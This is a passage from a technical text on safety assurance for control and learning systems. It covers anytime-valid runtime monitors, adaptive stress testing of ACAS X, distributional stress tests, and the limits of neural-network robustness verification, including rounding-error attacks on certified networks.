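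The monitor tracks a number called its wealth, which starts at 1. Before each reading it sets a stake λ between 0 and 1, and after the reading it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λs, where s is the reading's score. The score is never below −1, and its expected value is zero or less if the assumption holds. In that case wealth is not expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life is therefore at most 5%. The readings need not be independent, as long as the expected score at each step is zero or less given everything that came before.

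For the cart, suppose we assume that the chance of a push above 0.12 metres is never more than 1.5%, whatever has happened so far. With a constant stake of 0.1, a smaller push multiplies the wealth by 0.9 and a larger one by about 7.57. Two large pushes at the start raise an alarm. After 44 steps without a large push, the wealth has fallen below 0.01, and it takes four large pushes in a row to raise an alarm, compared with seven after 100 such steps.

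Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, reduce this loss by keeping some of the initial wealth in reserve for fresh bets, and by staking nothing while past scores are unfavourable. They monitor supermartingale certificates, functions of a system's state whose expected change at each step must stay below a set limit for a safety proof to hold. If the expected score is at least ε at every step and no score exceeds 1, a constant stake of ε/2 detects the failure with probability at least 1 − γ within

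(8/ε²) ln(1/(δργ))

steps, where δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm and ρ is the wealth available when the failure begins. With ρ = 1 and both probabilities at 5%, this is about 4,800 steps for ε = 0.1 and 480,000 for ε = 0.01.

The simulation tests of the method used 50 runs for each setting. One version of the monitor weighted all past readings equally when choosing its stake, and another gave more weight to readings from states close to the present one.

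| Change to the system | Steps that violate the certificate | Detected, equal weights | Detected, nearby states | Median delay, nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 24.9% | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 3,043 readings |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 37.6% | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 732 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 28,507 |
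| Controller 5% weaker | 100% | 19 of 50 | 16 of 50 | – |
| Controller 20% weaker | 100% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 2,264 |

The building and the tanks violated the certificate only in some states and satisfied it on average, so averaging with equal weights hid the failure. The controller that was 5% weaker violated it at every step, but both versions of the monitor missed the violation in most runs because the effect was small compared with the random variation. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate holds.

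*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the betting method to a function B that is at least 1 wherever the system is unsafe and whose expected value never rises. If B is valid, a system that starts at x becomes unsafe with probability at most B(x). The monitor gives less weight to older changes in B. With equal weights, the changes would add up to B's current value minus its starting value, and an early fall could hide a recent rise.

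Cao and colleagues also let the alarm threshold vary during a run of fixed length. With a 5% false-alarm level and 400 steps, starting at a threshold of 7.4 instead of 20 gives earlier warnings but raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 5% to about 13.6%. They prove that no fixed schedule can drop below 20 at any step and still guarantee 5% in every case. Because the monitor restarts with each run, the 5% limit applies to each run separately. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 100 runs within 5%, operators could divide the 5% equally among the runs, but this raises the threshold to 2,000 and makes real failures harder to detect.

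An alarm from this monitor is evidence against the certificate, not a forecast of a crash. A system can move towards danger without triggering an alarm if its motion remains consistent with the certificate, since even a valid certificate may allow a few unsafe runs. Still, when Cao and colleagues used alarms to trigger a prepared intervention on a learned robot policy, unsafe runs fell. Monitoring took only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

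A monitor can also test the whole model instead of one condition in a proof. In *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025), "alignment" means agreement between a probabilistic model and the real system. The monitor compares each predicted distribution with the state that follows, and reports an interval for the model's average accuracy so far. In tests on modified benchmark models, it could often identify which of two models predicted better after a few hundred observations. The paper acknowledges that, without assumptions about the environment, a good record is little evidence of future accuracy. Users can give more weight to transitions that matter for safety, because a model can predict ordinary behaviour well and be wrong about the rare step that leads to an accident.

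### Retreating when the bound looks wrong

Fisac and colleagues built a complete system around such a check, with a learned disturbance bound, a safe set and a controller that takes over.

1. A Gaussian process, the statistical model that SafeOpt uses, estimates the forces missing from the quadrotor's model. At each height and speed, the disturbance set is the interval that should contain the missing force with 95% probability.
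2. A computer solves a game in which the controller tries to keep the quadrotor between floor and ceiling, while an opponent picks the worst force in the interval. The result V(x) is the smallest clearance the controller can guarantee from state x, and the safe set contains all states where V(x) is at least zero.
3. Inside the safe set, the learning algorithm may do anything. At the edge, a safety controller takes over and steers towards larger values of V.
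4. After each new measurement, the system recalculates the probability that the true force lies in the interval. If this falls below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over even in the middle of the safe set.

If new measurements move the estimated force by one standard deviation and leave its spread unchanged, the probability that the old interval contains the true force drops from 95% to 83%. A move of two standard deviations reduces it to 48%. Calculating this probability is fast, while recomputing the safe set took about two seconds in the experiments and can take minutes.

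Fisac and colleagues prove that the safety controller keeps the quadrotor safe even if the bound fails at some states, as long as it holds at every state where V equals some single value between zero and V's present value. These states form a closed boundary inside the safe set. Checking the bound along a whole boundary requires a joint probability over many states, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points. In the flights, Fisac and colleagues therefore used only the probability at the current state, which supports only the claim that V is probably not shrinking at that moment.

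In the first flight, the learning algorithm started in mid-air with all its settings at zero, so the quadrotor fell. The safety controller caught it above the floor, and within a minute the quadrotor was roughly following its intended path. In the second flight, described earlier, 10 seconds of data had produced a safe set that was too large. The measured forces kept approaching the edge of the interval, and the monitor kept the quadrotor away from the ground until a better bound was ready. The same check moved the quadrotor out of the wind in the fan experiment.

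### Sensors, deadlines and fallbacks

A monitor can check only what its sensors measure. Suppose the cart's sensor slowly slips until it reads 0.3 metres less than the true error. The steering acts on the reading r(k), so the true error changes by −0.2 r(k) + w(k). Once the slipping stops, the reading changes by the same amount, so r(k+1) = 0.8 r(k) + w(k), which is the equation the monitor uses. Every push looks normal in the readings, yet with W = 0.15 the true error can reach 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05 metres. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) makes the general point that even an ideal monitor can misestimate the risk when observations don't match the system's true state. To detect the slip, the cart needs a second sensor or a mark on the floor at a known distance from the line.

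Monitors also have to detect a violated assumption early enough to allow a response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that, for each monitored assumption, designers specify the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event. It also warns that monitors can fail, for example by relying on stale information or raising so many alerts that operators stop responding.

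A steady push of 0.25 metres drives the cart into the shelves at the eighth step. If the emergency brake needs three steps to stop the cart, the alarm has to come by the fourth step. A check for any push above 0.15 metres raises the alarm at the first step. The betting monitor with a constant stake raises it at the second step if it has just started and at the fourth after 44 quiet steps, but after 100 quiet steps it raises it at the seventh, which is too late.

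An alarm is useful only if the system has something safe to do next. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that runtime assurance needs a backup and a rule for switching to it. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) requires designers to prove in advance that the switch can occur only in states where the backup is safe. The proof also assumes that switching is instantaneous. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) bounds the total risk by adding the chance that the design-time certificate is wrong to the per-step chance that the monitor lets an unsafe action through, summed over all steps. With a 1% chance of a wrong certificate and a 0.01% chance per step of letting an unsafe action through, the bound for a 1,000-step run is 11%.

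Those proofs also depend on assumptions, and *Physical AI* (2026) warns that one failure in sensing, modelling or timing can defeat both the check on an action and the fallback. Designers can look for this by supposing that the alarm was correct and checking whether the fallback's proof still holds without the assumption that the alarm refuted.

Fisac and colleagues' system passes only in part, because it computes its safety controller from the same disturbance bound that the monitor has just flagged as doubtful. The quadrotor retreated from the fan successfully because the wind was strongest near the ground, so climbing took it back to where the bound held. If the wind had been that strong throughout the room, no safety boundary would have been sound, and the safety controller would have had no guarantee.

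The cart's designer could switch to the stronger steering considered earlier, which tolerates pushes of up to 0.28 metres. This fallback is proven safe for a push of 0.25 metres, but it needs a working sensor and still assumes a largest push. The brake works without the sensor but depends on grip. If water on the floor caused the large pushes, it may also lengthen the stop from three steps to five, making an alarm at the fourth step too late. A steel rail in front of the shelves needs neither grip nor a sensor, although someone still has to decide how hard a cart might hit it.

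## Stress-testing a guarantee

A stress test looks for failures before the cart runs, usually in simulation, whereas a runtime monitor checks for false assumptions while the cart is moving. The guarantee rules out failures inside the assumed set, so any failure there reveals an error in the proof, the simulator or the code. Failures are possible outside the set, and engineers want to know how far outside they begin and how bad they are.

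Suppose the designer assumed W = 0.15 and proved that the error never exceeds 0.75 metres, but the steering software uses readings that are two steps old. The cart then follows e(k+1) = e(k) − 0.2 e(k−2) + w(k). In a simulation that starts on the line with a steady push of 0.15 metres, the error climbs to 0.78 metres at the ninth step. The cart is well short of the shelves, so a test that only counted collisions would miss the bug. When the disturbance stays inside the assumed set, testers should check the error against the proven limit of 0.75 metres.

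### Searching for failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that need only a simulator, not access to the system's internal workings. Falsification searches for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. It usually relies on a score that is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't. For the cart, the score could be 1 minus the largest error in the run.

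Random sampling is a slow way to find a failure. If each push is drawn uniformly from −0.25 to 0.25 metres, the cart's error has a standard deviation of 0.24 metres, so the shelves are more than four standard deviations away. An optimizer can change one push at a time and keep the changes that lower the score. It soon finds that a steady push of 0.25 metres moves the cart to the shelves in eight steps.

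Most systems are harder to search than the cart because the optimizer can get stuck at a sequence where every small change raises the score, even though a failure exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing, one of the algorithms in the survey, sometimes accepts a higher-scoring sequence to escape.

### Finding the likeliest failure

A falsifier may return a failure that would almost never happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most probable one. They give every simulated run a total reward made up of

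- log p(x) for each step, where p(x) is the probability density of the disturbance x at that step
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- minus the miss distance if it doesn't, so that near misses score better than safe runs.

With a large enough bonus, the run with the highest reward is the failure most likely to occur. The algorithm controls the simulator only through its random seeds, each of which fixes the disturbance at one step.

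1. Reset the simulator to the starting situation.
2. Follow the tree of seed sequences tried so far. At each branch, either add a new seed or reuse an old one, favouring seeds that have earned high rewards or that have seldom been tried.
3. On reaching a sequence that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Calculate the run's reward and update the average reward of every choice that led to it.
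5. Save the run if it is the best so far, and start again.

Replaying the best sequence of seeds reproduces the failure exactly.

Lee and colleagues used this to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as a compiled program, so the researchers could not inspect its internal state. They took 100 starting situations for two aircraft from a statistical model of American air traffic and ran the search 2,000 times on each, letting it choose how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The search found a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of the situations. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none.

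Several of these near-collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond. In a separate test with three aircraft, the search found cases in which all three received conflicting messages and were told to fly at the same vertical rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

The search chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause trouble, so the 18% does not estimate how often ACAS X fails. In nearly six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000.

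The search can also compare two versions of a system by looking for situations in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best runs for each. In 28 of these 27,000 runs, ACAS X had a near-collision and the older system, TCAS, did not. A search for the reverse found 39 runs in which only TCAS had a near-collision. An average safety record would not show the 28 cases in which ACAS X, the safer system, did worse.

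The disturbance model determines which failures count as likely. Suppose the cart's pushes are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. The most likely way to reach the shelves is then a series of growing pushes that ends with 0.18, 0.23, 0.29 and 0.36 metres. That series has a probability density more than a trillion times that of eight steady pushes of 0.25 metres. But if the pushes come from wind through an open door, they are not independent, and the steady push may be the more realistic danger. Lee and colleagues also assume independence between steps.

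Adaptive stress testing is still used, for example in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that it tends to return crashes that no driver could have avoided, and often the same kind of crash. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of useful failures.

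### When the search finds nothing

The search found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 encounters. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether none was possible or the algorithm missed one. An optimizer selects its runs, so the number without a failure can't be converted into a probability of failure.

Randomly drawn runs can bound the probability of failure. By the calculation used earlier for conformal bounds, 2,995 independent runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that this probability is below 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality, as given in the survey by Corso and colleagues, would require about 1.84 million runs. Both bounds hold only for the distribution that generated the runs.

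Testers can also measure how much of the space of possible disturbances they have covered. One such measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest gap between tests. For the cart, changing every push by at most 0.01 metres changes the error by at most 0.05 metres, so tests spaced closely enough could prove safety inside the set. But trying every combination of 15 values for each of only eight pushes would already take 2.6 billion tests.

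If failures are possible but rare, importance sampling can estimate their probability with far fewer runs. It draws disturbances from a distribution q that makes failures common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail.

Suppose failures have probability 0.001 under p, and q makes every failing sequence 500 times as likely. About half the runs sampled from q then fail, and each failure is weighted by 1/500. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 3% of the true probability. Sampling from p directly would need about a million runs for the same precision.

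In practice nobody knows the best q, because it depends on the failures the testers are trying to find. If q almost never produces some kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and the testers may not be able to tell from the runs. This is a particular risk when they build q from the results of falsification, because falsification tends to converge on a single failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out.

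### The smallest shift that breaks the requirement

A stress test can also work backwards from a failed requirement to find the smallest change in conditions that would cause the failure. The info-gap robustness radius has this form. For the cart's hard bound, the smallest such change is 0.2 metres. The same approach can be used to find the smallest change in a probability distribution that would cause a failure.

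Suppose the cart hits the shelves on one trip in 1,000, and the operators would accept at most one in 100. To raise a failure probability from p to q with the smallest KL divergence, multiply the probability of every failing trip by q/p and shrink the rest equally. The divergence is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, this is 0.01 ln 10 + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999), or about 0.014. A tenfold increase in collisions is a small change by this measure because it would be hard to notice. Even at the higher rate, the cart has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without a collision.

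The operators can judge whether 0.014 is a comfortable margin by comparing it with past shifts. Suppose they measure a divergence of 0.004 between two warehouses, 0.009 between two software versions and 0.06 between summer and winter. The first two shifts were too small to cause a tenfold increase in the collision rate. The seasonal shift was large enough, but may not have done so. For example, doubling the trips through the rough aisle, the change considered earlier, produces a divergence of 0.044, three times the margin. Yet if the collision rate in each aisle stays the same, the overall rate can at most double, to 0.002.

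The margin and the measured shift must be in the same unit. Divergences of independent steps add up, so for a trip of 1,000 steps with one push each, a margin of 0.014 per trip is only 0.000014 per push. A shift measured from individual pushes is reassuring only if it is below that.

Sampling error also raises the measured divergence. If operators sort two logs of 200 readings each into ten bins, the divergence averages about 0.045 even when nothing has changed. With 2,000 readings in each log, the average falls to about 0.0045. Coarse bins can hide a real shift, because changes within a bin don't affect the measured divergence.

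### Moving readings as well as reweighting them

The KL calculation only changes how often recorded events occur. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, also allow the recorded values to change. Their measure is the lowest average cost of a shift that raises a model's expected loss to a chosen level r. Turning a data point ẑ into z and changing its weight from 1 to w costs

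θ₁ w d(z, ẑ) + θ₂ φ(w),

where d is the squared distance between the old and new inputs, φ is the function behind a divergence such as KL, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the prices of moving and reweighting. The new weights must average 1. If θ₁ is infinite, only reweighting is possible. If θ₂ is infinite, only the values can change.

In a simplified version of the cart's log, 10% of pushes are 0.12 metres and the rest are 0.03 metres. Reweighting alone cannot make 20% of pushes reach 0.2 metres, because no push in the log is that long. Moving all the large pushes and a ninth of the small ones to 0.2 metres incurs a penalty of 0.00353θ₁. Doubling the weight of the large pushes and then moving them incurs a penalty of 0.00128θ₁ + 0.044θ₂, which is smaller if θ₁ is more than about 20 times θ₂. Measuring the pushes in centimetres would multiply the squared distances by 10,000, so the values of θ₁ and θ₂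 are meaningful only for a fixed choice of units.

Blanchet and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For each input, they calculated the smallest shift that would raise the error rate to 40% if only that input's values and the weights could change. Both models were notably sensitive to the input that records whether a person is American Indian, so the researchers checked accuracy by racial group. The neural network was right for 82% of people overall but only 72% of those in the worst-served group. Training it to withstand changes in the sensitive input markedly improved its accuracy for that group.

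The calculation was useful here for deciding where to look. California's population is unlikely to change in a way that alters people's recorded race and nothing else, and the evidence of unequal accuracy came from the separate check.

In another comparison, which models were more stable depended on the penalties assigned to moving and reweighting data. Models trained on deliberately altered inputs were more stable when the penalty for moving was low, while models trained to emphasise examples with high losses did better when the penalty for reweighting was low. Anyone who reports a smallest shift therefore needs to report the penalties used to calculate it.

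### Is the smallest shift plausible?

Critics can object that such a shift is an artefact of the chosen distance and may never occur. In the KL example, every failing trip becomes ten times as common while the other trips keep their relative frequencies. It's hard to think of anything in a warehouse that would cause this. Thams and colleagues raise a similar objection, using the example of a hospital that tests only healthy patients.

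Banks face the same difficulty. In a stress test, a bank or its regulator calculates the losses that a hypothetical recession would cause. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, argue that handpicked scenarios can omit dangerous cases or include ones too implausible to matter. They limit the KL divergence from the nominal model in advance, then search for the worst distribution within that limit. Under suitable conditions the worst case multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to

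exp(θ × loss),

with θ chosen so that the divergence just reaches the limit. For the cart, where the loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, this raises all failing trips by the same factor, as before. A limit of 0.014 allows a collision rate of 1%, and a limit of 0.044 allows 2.1%. The calculation is the reverse stress test with the known and unknown quantities exchanged. Makam, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2026), in *Stress Testing with f-divergences*, treat both directions as minimising a divergence under constraints.

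Limiting the size of the shift answers part of the objection, because a designer can disregard larger shifts even if they break the requirement. But in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) write that the limit "has to be chosen by hand", and that no set of axioms singles out KL or any other divergence for measuring risk. A shift can also have a low divergence even if nothing could cause it.

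They also acknowledge that a KL ball leaves out events with zero probability under the nominal model. They reply that one can add distributions close to those in the ball with a negligible effect on the worst expected loss. This is reasonable for a portfolio whose value changes smoothly. But for the cart, a distribution close to the log may contain a rare push of 0.6 metres, which adds little to the average error but can cause a collision.

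Plausibility limits can also have technical faults, such as depending on the number of quantities in the model. Suppose the limit is a region that contains 95% of the nominal distribution. With one normally distributed quantity, it allows moves of up to 1.96 standard deviations. With ten independent quantities, a spherical region allows any one of them to move up to 4.28 standard deviations, even if the other nine have no effect on the loss. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009) proposes a measure that avoids this dependence.

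More recent work bases plausibility on other evidence. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) looks for the configurations in which a rare loss is most likely, much as adaptive stress testing does, so the result depends on how well the model describes rare events. Vallotto (2025) assesses the scenarios in the European Union's bank stress tests partly by comparing them with history. The cart's operators could similarly ask which floor, load or season might produce the worst distribution.

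### Limiting the damage outside the set

Once testers know how a system fails outside the set, the designer may be able to make the failure less abrupt. Globalized robust optimization builds this into the design problem. Instead of requiring good performance only inside a set U, it requires

violation at w ≤ α × (distance from w to U) for every w considered.

Inside U the distance is zero, so the requirement must hold in full. Outside U, the system may violate it by at most α per unit of distance from U. Robust satisficing limits deterioration similarly, but it measures distance from a single nominal distribution, so it has no region in which the target must hold exactly.

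Suppose the designer wants the cart to stay within 0.75 metres for pushes up to 0.15 metres. For larger pushes, the error may exceed 0.75 metres by at most four times the amount by which the largest push exceeds 0.15. If the steering removes a share g of the error at each step, the worst error is the largest push divided by g. The first condition therefore requires g to be at least 0.2, its current value. The second requires 1/g to be at most 4, so g must be at least 0.25. With this stronger steering, the cart reaches the shelves when steady pushes exceed 0.25 metres instead of 0.2.

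The designer still has to choose α and U. A slope can't replace a hard limit, because an error of 1.01 metres means a collision however gradually the cart reached it. The 0.75-metre requirement is useful because it leaves space in front of the shelves.

Some systems can't have a finite slope. In the earlier example of a cart whose error grows by 10% per step when left alone, pushes above about 0.09 metres can make the error grow without limit. Simulations confined to smaller pushes might miss this, so testers need to simulate pushes outside the assumed set to see whether the error rises steadily or grows without limit.

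## Perturbation sets in neural network verification

A stress test tries one sequence of disturbances at a time. When engineers know a neural network's weights, they can instead use a verifier, a program that proves statements about infinitely many inputs at once. The assumed set then consists of network inputs, typically all those within a distance ε of one recorded input. Researchers call this set a perturbation set or an ε-ball.

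### What a verifier proves

Take an input x* that the network puts in class y, and let fᵢ(x) be the score it gives class i for input x. As Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the task, the verifier has to show that

f_y(x) ≥ fᵢ(x) for every class i and every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε.

For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel may change by up to ε at once. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement of this kind. Each proof covers the ball around one input, so a new camera image needs a new proof.

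Suppose a small network on the cart judges from two light sensors whether the floor is dry. The readings x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1, and the network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), m = h₁ − 2h₂.

It reports a dry floor if m is positive. With readings of 0.6 and 0.4, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0.2 and m is 0.6. The simplest verifier uses interval bounds, which means it computes the range of possible values one layer at a time.

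| ε | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Interval lower bound on m | True minimum of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.12 | 0.76 to 1.24 | 0 to 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 to 1.40 | 0 to 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.20 |

At ε = 0.05 the interval bound proves that the answer cannot change. At ε = 0.12 the answer still cannot change, but the interval bound fails to prove it because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires a low x₁, with the largest h₂, which requires a high x₁. A complete verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then m = 3x₂ − x₁, which is at least 0.12. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ is zero and m is at least 0.76. At ε = 0.20 the readings 0.8 and 0.2 give m = −0.2, a counterexample.

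Every max(0, ·) unit whose input may be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so the computation needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Leading verifiers therefore split into cases only where quickly computed bounds fail to settle the question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, works this way.

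The share of inputs that a verifier can certify may fall steeply as ε grows. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) tested a network on a standard power-grid problem and verified 54.5% of the grid's nodes at ε = 0.02, 2.2% at 0.05 and none at 0.1. Some of the unverified nodes may still be safe, like the cart's network at ε = 0.12.

### Where the usual ε values come from

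Most work on images uses a few values of ε. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compares methods of certified training, which trains a network so that a verifier can prove more about it. The table shows the method with the highest certified accuracy at each ε. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change within ε alters the answer. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

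| Images | ε | Ordinary accuracy, standard training | Ordinary accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.16% | 98.52% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.56% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2/255 | 91.27% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 47.96% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

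Researchers first used the ε-ball because it was convenient. They had found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier fail, and they wanted to measure how often. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy then proposed counting errors within a fixed distance ε of each test image, according to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote. If ε is small enough, the changed image must still show the same thing, so a computer can reuse the original label without anyone looking at the new image. The three researchers intended this as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones.

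This distance is also convenient because a limit on it gives each pixel its own range, and interval bounds take such ranges as input. Mao and colleagues study only this distance because they know of no deterministic certified training method that works at scale for any other.

Researchers often choose ε to suit the experiment. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) raises ε when the verifier proves a statement and lowers it when the statement is false, to find problems that are hard enough to compare algorithms. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) runs a similar search. This is a sensible way to compare verifiers, but the resulting ε depends on the network and the algorithm, not on the disturbances a camera or attacker could cause. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision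 Trees* (2025) finds that decision tree researchers have chosen ε arbitrarily for each dataset. It proposes picking the ε at which attacks reach a chosen success rate, but that value also depends on the model rather than the threat.

If the maker of the cart's light sensors guarantees their readings to within 0.05, ε = 0.05 has a physical basis. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes an industrial example, a wildfire detector whose designers wanted to know how blur affects it. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a formula for the blur, with four parameters for its position, spread and intensity. The formula was too complicated for existing verifiers, so the researchers trained a second network to approximate it and verified the two networks together. They consider the approximation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. For a strict proof, they would also need to bound that error and add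 it to the assumed set, as Wang and colleagues did for their polynomial controllers.

### Attackers who ignore the ball

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that the standard perturbation set matched few real attackers. More than fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer's team looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it. To make a self-driving car miss a stop sign, an attacker can knock the sign over.

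Distance in pixels is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change. The cart's network has the same problem. If the light dims by half, the readings fall from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.2. This change of 0.3 is twice the largest ε that any verifier could certify here, yet m stays positive. A change of only 0.2, up in one sensor and down in the other, reverses the answer.

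Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest defence then known for MNIST, designed for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, to show how little a defence might cover. When an attack could change the background freely but not the digit, the network misclassified every image. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, typically within six attempts and without any knowledge of the network.

The ball is still useful as a minimum test. An attacker who is allowed to repaint an image can also change it slightly, so a network that fails inside the ball also fails against this stronger attacker. Goodfellow adds that studying small changes can reveal basic weaknesses in networks and may later help security. But passing the test proves little about stronger attacks, and training a network to pass can make it less accurate on ordinary images. An attacker can then submit ordinary images until the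 network misclassifies one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified network in the table misclassifies 46% of ordinary images, compared with 9% for the standard one.

Goodfellow suggests weighting errors on clean and attacked inputs by how often an attacker is present. Suppose every attack within the ball defeats the standard network, while the certified network resists attacks at its certified rate. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the certified network makes fewer errors overall if attacks make up more than about 0.3% of inputs. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, attacks would have to make up more than half of inputs.

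Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certificates, and that the word "guaranteed" may create risks by raising users' expectations.

### Certified networks outside the ball

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that blur, rotation and changes in lighting usually leave the correct label unchanged but can move an image far outside the ball. Mao and colleagues tested certified networks on MNIST-C, a set of digits altered in 15 ways, including rotation, blur and fog, none of which were used in training. Certified training did better than standard training on every alteration except brightness, where it failed. Compared with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images without seeking a proof,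 it did better on images reduced to their edges and worse on images with an added stripe. Results on altered CIFAR-10 photographs were consistent with these.

Certified training can therefore help outside the ball, but the certificate is of little use in predicting where. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not reliably do better on the altered images, and the ε used in training seldom mattered much. The measure also favors networks with low accuracy on unaltered images, because it divides accuracy on altered images by that number. A network with 54% accuracy on both gets a perfect score, while one that starts at 91% and loses two-fifths of its accuracy scores lower, even though it classifies as many altered images correctly.

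Verifiers can also work directly with a set of rotations, which is easier to relate to a tilted camera than a limit on pixel changes. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) divided rotations of up to 40 degrees either way into 200 small ranges and tried to verify each one for MNIST digits. It verified 82.1% of the ranges, but an image is certified only if all 200 are verified, and only 15% of the images met that requirement.

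### Exact arithmetic

All these proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers. Computers keep a fixed number of digits and round after every operation. In single precision, a common format that keeps 24 binary digits, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 after adding 1 therefore gives 0, while subtracting it first gives 1. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, both orders give 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and the order of addition can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together.

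*Reluplex* (2017) introduced one of the first verifiers for neural networks. The verifier measured its accumulated rounding error at intervals and corrected it when it grew too large, but the paper acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors could be exploited systematically. They dimmed ordinary images until a complete verifier barely certified them, then searched inside the certified ball for an image that the network misclassified when run. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of running the same network, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of those successes, out of 64 cases in which they tried it.

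Jia and Rinard chose images at the very edge of certification, so their success rate does not measure how often ordinary certificates fail. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations around unaltered test images.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger ball than necessary, for example with ε = 0.1 when the claim is only for 0.09999, because the verifiers they examined did not guarantee that their own errors were smaller than the margin, and because someone who designs the network can magnify its rounding errors. Jia and Rinard suggest either bounding the rounding error of the particular program that runs the network, or restricting the network to coarse steps so that rounding to the nearest step removes the error.

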